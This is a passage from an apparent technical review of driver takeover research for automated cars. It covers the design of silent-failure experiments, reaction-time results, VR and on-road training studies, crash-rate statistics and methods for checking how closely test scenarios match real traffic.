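Ansar and Farooq found that drivers who knew what was coming took 2.63 seconds on average to respond to a request. They multiplied this by 1.35, a factor from earlier work on road design, to estimate 3.55 seconds for a surprised driver. The German figures imply a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.1, which would give 3.8 to 5.6 seconds. If surprise instead adds a fixed delay of 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, the estimate would be 2.9 to 3.4 seconds. We can't tell from this experiment which estimate is right, because none of its drivers were surprised.

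Ansar and Farooq then classed any response slower than 3.55 seconds as unsafe, whether or not the driver was in danger. That threshold is an adjusted average. They left drives that ended in a crash out of this analysis.

They also compared first and later takeovers, but only voluntary ones. An index of how unevenly the car accelerated and braked fell from 0.84 after the first takeover to 0.68 after the second and 0.59 after later ones, while sideways stability didn't change. The drivers seem to have become smoother with practice, but the three figures come from 109, 37 and 14 takeovers, and people who chose to take over three times may already have differed from the rest. Voluntary takeovers also don't show how people learn to handle an emergency.

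Researchers still repeat events because they then need far fewer participants. Suppose reaction times vary with a standard deviation of one second, and half of that variance comes from lasting differences between people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-second difference between two displays, a team would need about 126 people if each person met one failure with one display. It would need about 34 if each person met one failure with each display, and about ten if each met four failures with each display. However, the smaller studies would measure how drivers react when they are ready for a failure, which may differ from how they react to an unexpected one.

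A sensible compromise is to give every driver one surprise event after a long uneventful drive, then run the repeated events. The team assigns the displays at random for the surprise event and analyses it separately. With 60 drivers, the team could detect a difference of about 0.7 seconds between the displays in the surprise event, and much smaller differences in the repeated events. If the displays rank the same way in both parts, the more precise comparison from the repeated events is easier to trust.

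Including drives without a failure also helps, because drivers watch less intently when they can't be sure a failure is coming. If only two of the eight automated drives at Delft had contained a failure, the team would have collected 48 failures instead of 192, but drivers would have had less reason to watch every motorcyclist.

### The Delft experiment and its results

Each Delft drive covered 1.4 km in about 103 seconds, during which the car had to overtake nine vehicles and met five oncoming ones. Drivers drove once by hand before the eight automated drives, each of which included a silent failure, a rate of about 35 failures per hour of automated driving. The researchers changed the position of the targeted motorcyclist from drive to drive, so drivers could learn that the danger would come from a motorcyclist but not where it would appear.

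The experiment compared shared control, where the driver and the automation both push on the wheel, with traded control, where the automation gives way to the driver. Each driver drove four times in each mode, in random order. The researchers wanted to know whether drivers felt in control and whether their behaviour showed it.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference, in standard deviations | p-value |
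|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers per drive | More | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Strongest push on the wheel | Weaker | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Opposing forces on the wheel, steering corrections, jerkiness, distance from the automation's path | No clear difference | 0.10 or less | 0.36 or more |

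The table gives differences in units of standard deviation, as George and colleagues do in their main results, so it doesn't show whether "shorter" means a tenth of a second or a whole second.

The first two rows are also weaker evidence than their p-values suggest, because the team had to define a response differently in each mode. Under shared control, it was the moment when the driver's force opposed the automation's, so a driver who was only holding the wheel steady might be recorded as responding before noticing anything. Under traded control, it was the moment when the automation disengaged. The takeover counts have a similar problem. Under traded control, the automation re-engaged only after the driver had let go for more than a second, so several quick corrections could count as one takeover, whereas under shared control each could count separately.

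The weaker push on the wheel doesn't depend on these definitions and is probably a real effect. The p-value of 0.03 for time to collision is weak evidence, because the team tested eight differences.

After each automated drive, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as whether they had sufficient control and whether the car understood their intentions. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This link (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a correction for 15 tests.

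Another link was the opposite of the one predicted, since drivers who reacted later felt more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which may make drivers feel more in control. The link (p = 0.014) would not be significant after the same statistical correction, so it may be due to chance. If the link is real, drivers' sense of control is a poor guide to their safety.

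Drivers also rated shared control higher for control, understanding, cooperation, safety and trust, though the researchers label these comparisons exploratory. In written comments, some drivers described the forces under traded control as invasive. One felt less responsible on monotonous straight stretches, but the experiment could barely test such conditions because a failure occurred every 103 seconds.

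Besides the fixed speed and the sample of mostly students and academics, George and colleagues acknowledge that people may take more risks in a simulator and that many of the drivers had little experience of automated cars. One question per concept is a crude measure, and feeling in control doesn't prove that a driver is in control. They also note that a short session can't show how people adapt over days, and they offer the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method.

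Some conclusions hold despite these limits. For alert drivers who know that failures are coming, the form of steering assistance changes how hard they push on the wheel and probably how quickly they respond. Steering against the automation makes it feel less cooperative. Both findings come from comparing the same people across modes, and the random order keeps practice from systematically favouring one mode.

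The experiment can't show how quickly an unprepared driver would notice the motorcyclist, and George and colleagues report no collision rate. They suggest that shared control may counteract complacency, the habit of trusting automation too much to monitor it. But a driver who meets a failure in every drive has little chance to become complacent, so testing that idea would require hours of flawless automation followed by a single failure.

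The team has published its data, so anyone could check whether drivers responded more slowly to the first failure than to the eighth. Comparing the two modes on first failures alone would leave only about 12 drivers in each mode and would miss differences smaller than about 1.1 standard deviations. The reaction-time difference, if it held for first failures, would be large enough to detect.

### Silent failures in the dark and behind obstacles

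Wang and colleagues tested whether their windscreen graphics help drivers catch a silent failure. They divided 48 drivers among four displays and two lighting conditions, with six people in each combination. Three of the six hazards were in plain view, and the other three started out hidden, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle.

Hidden hazards and darkness delayed takeovers the most. Drivers took over with about 1.06 seconds less remaining before the collision when the hazard was hidden than when it was visible, and about 0.59 seconds less at night than by day. On average, they took over with 1.1 seconds remaining.

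At 50 km/h, a car covers 15 metres in that average of 1.1 seconds and needs about 13 metres to stop if it brakes at the 7.59 m/s² used in earlier examples. A driver with less than 0.9 seconds left would hit a stationary obstacle unless they steered round it. Individual times had a standard deviation of about a second, so many of the takeovers counted as successes probably came too late to avoid a stationary obstacle by braking alone.

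The displays had no clear direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drawing boxes around detected objects raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays work by improving awareness. However, drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, and someone who had just avoided a pedestrian may remember having been more aware. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can bias such ratings. They also calculated that the study had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays, so it can't rule out a direct benefit.

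The published results contain two inconsistencies. Forty-eight drivers with six events each should give 288 events, but the count of takeovers covers only 218. Drivers therefore missed between 11% of the failures, if they took over in all 70 uncounted events, and 35%, if they took over in none of them. The discussion also describes drivers as more aware at night, while the results show the opposite. The finding that darkness delays takeovers doesn't depend on the awareness ratings.

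### Malfunctions staged for crash reconstruction

The Ingolstadt researchers copied a fault from real cars. They had driven a Volkswagen and a Tesla along a winding country road and recorded how the assistance let each car run wide. The rules limit such a system to a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², or about 86 km/h on the simulated curve, which had a 190-metre radius. Above that speed, the simulated car drifted across the centre line towards an oncoming vehicle 2.75 seconds away. The warning came 0.35 seconds after the car crossed the line.

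One of the 32 drivers was steering by hand. The other 31 all left their lane, and all said they realised they had to act when they saw the car's position at the line. They spent an average of 1.91 seconds on the wrong side, which left about 0.8 seconds before they would have met the oncoming car. Thirty of them only steered, and one also braked.

The researchers split the steering response into 0.37 seconds to start moving the hands, 0.44 seconds to bring them to the wheel and 0.65 seconds to turn it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* recommends that crash experts use a total of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, against 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for manual driving. Because of the extra time for the hands, an expert who used the manual figures could blame a driver for a crash that nobody in that position could have avoided.

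But the recommended range is too narrow for judging an individual. It adds up the 90% confidence intervals for the three averages, so it describes the uncertainty about an average driver. If the three parts vary independently, the published standard deviations imply that about 95% of individual drivers would fall between roughly 0.7 and 2.3 seconds, so a driver who took two seconds was slow but not abnormal.

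In the second malfunction, the car braked hard for a vehicle that was turning off the road, with a truck close behind. Drivers could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Seven of the 32 drivers pressed it before the car stopped. Nine rested a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, another seven pressed the brake, and nine did nothing. The seven who succeeded took 1.91 seconds on average, during which a car braking at 5 m/s² slows by 34 km/h.

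Most drivers probably behaved reasonably, given that a collision warning was sounding and they couldn't know it was false. Reading about the system didn't help noticeably, since two of the seven drivers who overrode the braking had read the sheet and five hadn't. The group that hadn't read it also had more experience of driver assistance, so the experiment can't separate the effects of reading and experience.

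Each person faced each malfunction once, and half faced the curve first, so these drivers were closer to being surprised than those in the other three experiments. But this design meant that only 31 or 32 people faced each event. That is enough when all 31 leave their lane, but the researchers say that seven successful overrides are too few to establish a reaction time.

### Takeover times across many studies

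When the car does request a takeover, drivers take 2.72 seconds on average across the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, though the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. Drivers of manufacturers' test cars are probably practised and alert, so the simulator is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

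Drivers respond faster when they have less time. The table gives average results from four of the experiments that Liang and colleagues summarise.

| Car's speed | Time available (s) | Average takeover time (s) | Time left over (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 3 | 2.07 | 0.93 |
| 60 km/h | 7 | 2.98 | 4.02 |
| 60 km/h | 11 | 3.47 | 7.53 |
| 60 km/h | 15 | 3.08 | 11.92 |
| 64 km/h | 5 | 2.05 | 2.95 |
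| 64 km/h | 10 | 2.60 | 7.40 |
| 97 km/h | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 97 km/h | 7 | 1.79 | 5.21 |
| 120 km/h | 5 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| 120 km/h | 7 | 2.89 | 4.11 |

At 60 km/h, giving drivers five times as long to take over added only about a second to their takeover time. That left nearly all the extra time for looking around and deciding what to do. A system may therefore appear to produce faster takeovers only because its request comes later, so a takeover time means little unless researchers also report how much time drivers had.

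Drivers also take longer to take over in heavy traffic. In an experiment with seven seconds available, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), which also gave drivers seven seconds, reports a strong and consistent effect from traffic and a less consistent effect from a memory task. Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices and visual tasks slow people down, while sounds and vibrations produce faster responses than a visual signal alone. They found no consistent effect of age.

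Most people respond fairly quickly but a few take far longer, so averages are a poor basis for deciding how much time a car should give drivers to take over. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that the meta-analysis used mean times, whereas collisions involve unusually slow drivers, and that it didn't examine how well people drove after taking over.

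One group of young drivers who were reading when asked to take over took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times follow a log-normal curve, which is common for data with a few very slow responses, one in twenty would need seven seconds or more, which is all the time many experiments allow. A designer who looked only at the average would see more than three seconds to spare. These drivers were in no hurry, however, and some would have moved faster in an emergency.

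Experimenters have recommended giving drivers anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds of warning before they must take over, partly because they judged success differently. One team settled on ten seconds for a safe and efficient takeover, while another found that older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues argue for adapting the time to the driver and the traffic, since too little leaves no room to recover and a very early request can look like a false alarm. A car can only do this if it detects that it needs the driver's help. In a silent failure, the driver has only the time that remains after noticing the problem.

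## Training drivers on rare events

Drivers take over faster after they have done it once. This spoils experiments on surprise, but it could help with training. If practising a failure in a headset prepared drivers as well as experiencing a real one, dealers could offer the practice to every buyer before the first drive.

### What trainers want to change

Buyers need to know what the system can't handle, such as roadworks or faded lane markings. They also need to be able to take over quickly without swerving. Their trust should match the system's reliability, because people who trust it too much stop watching the road, while those with too little trust switch off something that might have helped them.

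Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, argue that an owner's manual does little to prepare drivers for rare events. Few owners read all of it, and reading a rule doesn't build the skill of acting on it.

Better knowledge doesn't always change behaviour either. *Training for the safe activation of AVs matters* compared a training programme with an owner's manual. The trained drivers had a better understanding of when they could switch the automation on and found the decision easier, but they made no better decisions than the drivers who had read the manual.

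Matching trust to reliability is the hardest aim to test, because a trust rating can rise whether or not the system is reliable. *Is text based user manual enough* compared written, video and interactive guides using a more informative measure, how long drivers watched the road. Drivers who used the interactive guide watched the road for longer when the automation was unreliable. They also took over soonest after an unscheduled request, although they looked up no sooner than the others. The guide seems to have shortened the time between seeing the problem and acting on it.

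### A headset, a fixed simulator and a manual

In *Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers*, Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues (2018) trained 60 people to use a level 3 car, 20 by each of three methods. Everyone watched a short introductory video. One group then read eight slides on a laptop. The other two took an 11 km virtual drive in which a recorded voice taught them to hand over control and take it back. The drive included a request to take back control with ten seconds' warning, and an obstacle 300 metres further on. One group wore a headset and used a gaming wheel, and the other sat in a real Citroën cockpit facing a 65-inch screen.

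All 60 then drove for about 20 minutes in a more elaborate simulator, with a tablet to distract them. *Get Ready for Automated Driving with Mixed Reality* (Sportillo, 2019), a doctoral thesis prepared partly at the carmaker PSA, gives the average time they took to respond to each request.

| Takeover request | Manual | Fixed simulator | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (10 s warning) | 7.36 s | 3.80 s | 3.34 s |
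| Second (10 s warning) | 5.97 s | 3.01 s | 3.28 s |
| Third (5 s warning) | 3.20 s | 2.87 s | 2.84 s |

The 2018 paper gives averages of 5.15, 3.17 and 3.16 seconds across all three requests. The manual group's figures in the table average 5.51, not 5.15, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

Everyone responded before the warning period ended. People preferred the headset, but it gave almost the same results as the fixed simulator, so the benefit probably came from practising a takeover rather than from the headset. By the third request, the manual group had nearly caught up, though the shorter warning also made everyone respond faster.

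Responding sooner did not make the takeovers measurably safer. In one takeover, a stationary car blocked the lane. When drivers had steered far enough to miss it, the time to collision averaged 4.0 seconds in the manual group, 3.9 in the fixed-simulator group and 3.4 in the headset group. These differences could easily be due to chance. With 20 people per group and times that varied this much, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 2.3 seconds or more, so it can't rule out a useful improvement.

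The faster takeovers that Aldoski reports after virtual-reality training come from this experiment alone.

### From the simulator to a public road

A follow-up study, *On-Road Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Training* (Sportillo, Paljic and Ojeda, 2019), tested whether the training carried over to a real car. Another 60 people took part, again in groups of 20. One group watched a video on the car's central screen. Another sat in the real car wearing an augmented-reality headset, which laid instructions over the dashboard and showed films of takeovers. The third practised takeovers in a virtual-reality simulator with a wheel and pedals.

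Each person then drove about 25 km on a French freeway. European rules did not allow ordinary drivers to use level 3 cars on public roads, so the researchers faked the automation. Whenever the participant switched it on, a "test engineer" in the passenger seat drove the car using a steering wheel and pedals hidden by a panel. A second experimenter sat in the back and sent the takeover requests from a laptop. All 60 participants said afterwards that they had believed the car was driving itself.

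| Result | Video | Augmented reality | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to requests with 10 s warning | 3.07 s | 3.12 s | 2.08 s |
| Response to all requests | 4.50 s | 4.04 s | 3.47 s |
| Response to the first request | 8.2 s | 6.1 s | 5.8 s |
| People who could explain how to take over | 7 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Participants in every group switched the automation on correctly and took over in time, and nobody needed an emergency stop. The virtual-reality group responded faster than the video group, both to urgent requests and overall.

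That evidence is weaker than it looks. The overall comparison treats 234 requests as independent results, although they came from only 60 people. The figures for urgent requests can't be means, though they may be medians, because Sportillo gives 3.43 seconds for all the groups together, which is longer than any single group's figure. The gap of about two seconds on the first request was not statistically significant, and that request normally gave drivers 50 seconds' warning, so they had no reason to hurry.

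The advantage of virtual reality did not extend to older drivers. Among people over 56, the average time was 6.31 seconds in the virtual-reality group, 6.72 in the video group and 4.37 in the augmented-reality group. Each average comes from only seven people, but older drivers may find it harder to apply skills learned in a virtual car to a real one.

The study could not establish whether the training improved steering or braking on the road, because the car had no sensors to record its lane position or its distance from other vehicles and, for safety reasons, there was no untrained group. Trust rose in all three groups, but a careful human was driving the supposedly automated car, and it made no mistakes. The increase therefore doesn't show that these drivers would be suitably wary of a system that does make mistakes.

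### How much practice drivers need

Ebnali and colleagues could include an untrained group because they tested everyone in a simulator. They divided 84 people, aged 24 on average, into four groups of 21. Three groups had about an hour of training on a level 3 car, one by video and two in virtual reality. The two virtual-reality groups had the same headset and lessons, but one drove with a game controller and the other with a wheel and pedals. In the test, the car requested a takeover ten seconds before a blocked lane while the driver was watching a nature documentary.

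| Group | First urgent takeover | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 4.63 s | 32% |
| Video | 3.72 s | 46% |
| Virtual reality, game controller | 2.94 s | 63% |
| Virtual reality, wheel and pedals | 2.83 s | 66% |

Training with a wheel and pedals rather than a game controller made no significant difference to response time, but those who had used the wheel weaved less after taking over. During training, 43% of them reported moderate or severe disorientation, compared with 19% of those using the game controller. The published statistics imply that the comparison of first takeovers included only 72 people, although Ebnali and colleagues mention missing data for just three.

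By the second urgent takeover, the groups no longer differed significantly in response time. The untrained drivers had learned roughly as much from one takeover in the test as the others had from an hour of training. Training could still be useful, since a real driver's first urgent takeover may be the one that matters, but the result suggests that a few minutes of practice could replace most of the hour.

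*Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese guidelines from 2025 require carmakers to train the users of level 2 and level 3 systems, which gives carmakers a reason to find out how little training is enough. In the paper's experiment, in Guangzhou, 48 people who had held a licence for less than a year each received one takeover request in a practice drive. A third of them then learned only how to operate the system. Another third also learned about its limits, past crashes and the driver's legal responsibility. The remaining third had the same lessons as the second group and then practised four takeovers with feedback.

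In the test, both groups that had taken the lessons on limits and responsibility switched off the automation about 0.8 seconds sooner than the basic group. The four practice takeovers did not shorten this time further, perhaps because all the drivers had already experienced a takeover. Drivers who practised also stayed about 11 cm closer to the lane centre than the basic group and found the takeovers less demanding. The paper concludes that practice improved lane keeping more than the lessons alone did, but the difference between those two groups was not significant.

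Trust was the same in all three groups, so people can learn to take over better without their trust changing. Drivers who had practised also looked at their mirrors and the roadside more before the request came, which might help them notice a silent failure. But this wasn't tested, because in this experiment and the others above with published takeover times, an alarm always signalled when to act.

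### How long the effect lasts

Sportillo's two experiments, the one by Ebnali and colleagues, and the one in Guangzhou all tested people on the day they were trained, with a planned break of half an hour at most. A buyer might go months between a lesson at the dealership and the first urgent request to take over.

There is a little evidence on the effects of training over longer use. In a three-session study, one group of drivers used a tutor built into a simulated level 2 car during the first session, while another group read a brochure. The tutor reduced inappropriate reliance on the automation in all three sessions, but by the last one some of its users trusted the system too little.

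Research on pilots gives a rough guide to which skills drivers may lose when they rely on automation. *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) found that pilots who relied on automation kept their instrument scanning and aircraft control skills reasonably well. Their ability to keep track of the flight mentally seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. By analogy, drivers may still know how to take the wheel long after they have stopped watching for situations that require it.

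A study of how long drivers retain their training needs different people for each delay, because every test is also practice. If researchers test the same people after a week, a month and three months, the first test will probably give the untrained group enough practice to catch up. Testing 20 trained and 20 untrained drivers at each of the three delays takes 120 people, twice as many as in either of Sportillo's experiments.

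### Rehearsed events and unexpected ones

People may learn the rehearsed event and still fail at an unexpected one. In Sportillo's first experiment, the training included an obstacle and the test included a stationary car, both after a ten-second warning. Good results in such a test don't show that drivers could handle other kinds of events.

Airline pilots train far more than drivers, but they can still struggle to recognise an emergency that arises in an unfamiliar way. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes a study in which Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies arose as they had in training. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They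 knew what to do but had never practised recognising when to do it. Drivers who train only with an alarm also lack that practice.

Being startled makes it harder to recognize what is happening. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that the more a simulator event startled pilots, the more slowly they reacted to a separate listening task.

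The usual response is to make practice varied and unpredictable, as *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* recommends for pilots. A Dutch simulator experiment tested this on 20 airline pilots flying a small twin-engine aircraft that most of them hardly knew. All practised engine and rudder failures for about half an hour. Ten pilots knew exactly what would fail and repeated the same few cases in blocks. For the other ten, the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing, and they learned what had gone wrong only after their first attempt at each block.

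The pilots with unpredictable practice took longer to identify faults during training. Both groups then faced a surprise flight with a failing engine and a weakening rudder, a combination none of them had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

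With only ten pilots in each group, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% after unpredictable practice and from about 3% to 56% after predictable practice. These ranges barely overlap, so the advantage of unpredictable practice is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The two groups did equally well when the airspeed indicator failed, a fault unrelated to the practice. Unpredictable practice helped pilots apply a principle they had learned to a new situation, but there was no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general.

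None of the driver experiments above compared varied practice with predictable practice. A trainer could vary practice by changing the hazard and its position from drive to drive, leaving out the alarm in some failures and including drives where nothing goes wrong. The test should then use an event that was not in the training but requires the same skill. For example, drivers who have practised correcting a slow drift out of the lane on a straight road could be tested in a car that runs wide on a bend. If they do no better than untrained drivers, they have probably learned little beyond the exercise they practised.

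### Counting crashes instead of seconds

The driver experiments with published takeover times had 16 to 21 people per group, which is enough to detect a large difference in response time but far too few to measure an effect on crashes. The real test of training is whether it reduces crashes on the road, and measuring that would take a much larger trial. If one driver in 1,000 crashed each year with the automation switched on, and training halved that rate, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 trained and 47,000 untrained drivers for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

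Many buyers would also skip the training. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with partial driving automation systems* describes a more realistic set-up, in which people drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E over a 107-mile route with training materials in the car but no instruction to use them. If only half the buyers in the trial above took the training, the crash rate in the group offered it would fall by a quarter instead of a half. Each group would then need about 220,000 drivers, so only a large carmaker or insurer could run the trial.

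## Testing whether the scenarios represent real traffic

Few organisations could follow 220,000 drivers for a year, and the rarity of crashes also limits what a team can prove about the car itself. After running its scenarios, a team has to work out how high the true crash rate could still be and check whether the scenarios resemble the traffic the car will meet.

### What a clean record proves

If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance that it never happens in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, since any higher p would make the chance even smaller. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

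This calculation gave the earlier limits for small groups of drivers. If none of 30 drivers crashes, the bound is about 10% (9.5% by the exact formula). Lowering it to 1% would take 300 drivers without a crash, and 0.1% would take 3,000.

The same rule gives the distance a test fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, so the fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles (470 million km). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, which would require 273 million miles. A thousand cars driving 50,000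 miles a year each would need between five and six years to cover either distance.

A car twice as safe as the average would often fail this test, because it would be expected to have 1.5 deaths in 294 million miles and would have only a 22% chance of having none. With one death, the fleet would need about 465 million miles to support the same claim. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human at the wheel, but even if nobody had died, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the national rate.

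The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing environments can break those assumptions. A fleet that updates its software every few weeks is unlikely to drive 294 million miles with one version. The national rate is also a rough benchmark because it covers every kind of road, vehicle and driver, while a robotaxi may operate in only a few cities.

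Driving test miles is much more practical for less severe outcomes. If an outcome happens to human drivers once in 500,000 miles, the test requires only 1.5 million miles without that outcome, which a modest fleet can drive in a month or two.

### Weighting each scenario by its exposure

Scenario testing avoids most of this driving by going straight to the dangerous situations. To turn the results into a rate, a team uses the earlier sum for expected harm. It multiplies the exposure to each class of situation by the probability of a crash in that class, then adds the products.

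The sum is correct only if the classes don't overlap and together include every situation that can end in a crash. Each crash probability must also be an average over all the situations in its class, weighted by how often each occurs in traffic. If a class is "cut-ins with a gap under a second" and every driver faces a gap of 0.8 seconds, the result is weak evidence about the rest of the class.

To see how the uncertainty builds up, suppose a team tests a car with driver assistance on two classes of event, with 30 drivers per class.

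| Class | Exposure per million km | Crashes among 30 drivers | Estimated crashes per million km | 95% upper bound on that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Extreme | 0.5 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The estimate is 0.2 crashes per million km, all from the extreme class. The 30 drivers all coped with the hard events, but that result is still consistent with a crash probability of up to 9.5%. At 20 hard events per million km, this would mean up to 1.9 crashes per million km. The hard class therefore accounts for most of the uncertainty. The team would need 300 drivers to lower its bound to 0.2.

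Testing more drivers in the extreme class would hardly improve the estimate, because the weak point is the figure for how often extreme events occur. If they really occur 5 times per million km instead of 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.2 to 2, and no simulator result would reveal the mistake.

Estimates of how often a rare event occurs can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If an event appears once in a recording, the true average for recordings of that length could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. Observing ten events that occur 0.5 times per million km would require, on average, 20 million km of recorded traffic.

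Exposure to a silent failure is also the product of two rates. If a car overtakes close to a motorcycle 200 times per million km and its software misses the motorcycle once in every 400 of those overtakes, the driver faces the failure 0.5 times per million km. Traffic recordings can show how often these overtakes happen, but only tests of the real software can show how often it misses the motorcycle.

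Easy situations cause a different problem. If a car meets 1,000 mild events per million km, and all 30 drivers in a simulator test handle such an event without crashing, the upper bound on the crash rate is still 95 per million km, which is too high to be useful. For common situations, road data will give a far better figure than a simulator.

### Importance sampling

Testing rare classes more often than they occur and then correcting for it is a simple case of importance sampling. In the general method, each concrete scenario x has a probability f(x) of occurring in traffic and a probability g(x) of appearing in the test. The team chooses g so that dangerous scenarios come up often, and multiplies each result by the ratio of the two:

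crash probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose 1% of real cut-ins have a gap below half a second, and a team simulates 200 cut-ins, half of them with gaps that short. Each short-gap run gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other run gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 30 of the short-gap runs crash and none of the others do, the estimate is 30 × 0.02 / 200 = 0.003, or three crashes per thousand cut-ins. Ordinary random sampling would need about 14,000 runs for the same precision.

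That saving depends on the long-gap runs being safe. If one of them had crashed, it would have added 1.98/200 to the estimate, raising it from 0.003 to 0.013. A crash in a scenario the team thought harmless should therefore prompt more testing of such scenarios.

The method also needs both f and g. A search algorithm doesn't draw its tests from a known distribution, so the crashes it finds can't be weighted properly unless someone approximates g. A scenario that can't appear in the test contributes nothing to the estimate, however often it happens on the road.

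Drivers need to be weighted, just as scenarios do. If people over 60 do a quarter of the driving but make up 5% of a sample of 40, the two people in that group each get a weight of five, and the result may depend on how those two happened to react.

### Comparing scenarios with recorded traffic

Both the weighted sum and importance sampling assume that the team knows what real traffic looks like. Researchers have developed several methods for testing how closely a set of scenarios matches real traffic, which check different things.

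In *Scenario-Representativeness Checking* (2019), Möhlmann, Gerwinn and Garcia Padilla, engineers from the research institute OFFIS and the car-parts maker Hella, describe a hypothesis test for whether a scenario catalogue covers everything that happens in real traffic. The tester generates random concrete scenarios from the catalogue, collects recordings of real traffic, and checks whether the two sets appear to come from different processes, comparing only the features that matter to the car's requirements. The test estimates, with a stated confidence, the probability that a random real situation fits some entry in the catalogue. The engineers have applied it to intersection crossing and automated valet parking.

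The estimate applies only to traffic like that in the recordings, so a catalogue checked against dry motorways may still have large gaps in a snowy town. A catalogue with high coverage can also miss many dangerous situations. If 1,000 recorded situations all fit the catalogue, up to 0.3% of real situations might not. A car that met one situation per kilometre could then face up to 3,000 uncatalogued situations per million km, compared with 20.5 events in both classes of the invented example. Most would probably be harmless, but the test doesn't show which.

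Tests can also check whether generated scenarios vary in the way real ones do. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022) measured this for scenarios in which the car ahead brakes or another vehicle cuts in. The data came from 20 people driving one instrumented car on a set route, mostly on motorways. In 63 hours, the car recorded 1,150 braking scenarios and 289 cut-ins.

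1. They described each braking scenario with 53 numbers: 50 values for how hard the lead car was accelerating or braking over time, plus the duration, its initial speed and the initial gap.
2. They compressed those numbers into a few parameters that capture most of the variation. Four parameters captured 90.4% of it.
3. Using 80% of the recordings, they estimated how the parameters vary together and drew 10,000 new scenarios from that estimate.
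4. They compared the new scenarios with the 20% that they had held back.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats each set of scenarios as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. A generator could score well on this by copying the recordings it started from, although it would then add no variety. De Gelder and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

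score = D(test) + 0.25 × [D(test) − D(training)]

D(test) is the distance from the generated scenarios to the held-back recordings, and D(training) is their distance to the training recordings, which the generator used. A lower score is better, and the score rises if the generated scenarios are much closer to the training recordings than to the held-back ones. Replaying the training recordings scored 0.967, and the four-parameter generator scored 0.843.

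De Gelder and colleagues used the score to choose between generators, and it is good for that. It is a poor test of whether a set includes enough dangerous scenarios, because it averages over all of them. If a generator left out the most dangerous one in a thousand scenarios, and those lay five standard deviations from the rest, the distance would change by only about 0.005, which is the size of the random error in the published scores. About four in five test sets of 230 recordings would contain no such scenario anyway. The score also has no threshold for being close enough to traffic, so it can show only that one set is closer than another.

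Weather and roads also vary, and *Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes comparing their parameters, along with those of the traffic, across several data sources.

Ten scenarios are too few for any of these methods, but a team running a headset study of that size can still check where each chosen value falls in recorded traffic, for example by finding the share of recorded cut-ins with a gap of 0.8 seconds or less. If no recorded gap was that short, the team should describe the event as more extreme than anything in its data and give only an upper bound on exposure.

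### Validating synthetic crashes

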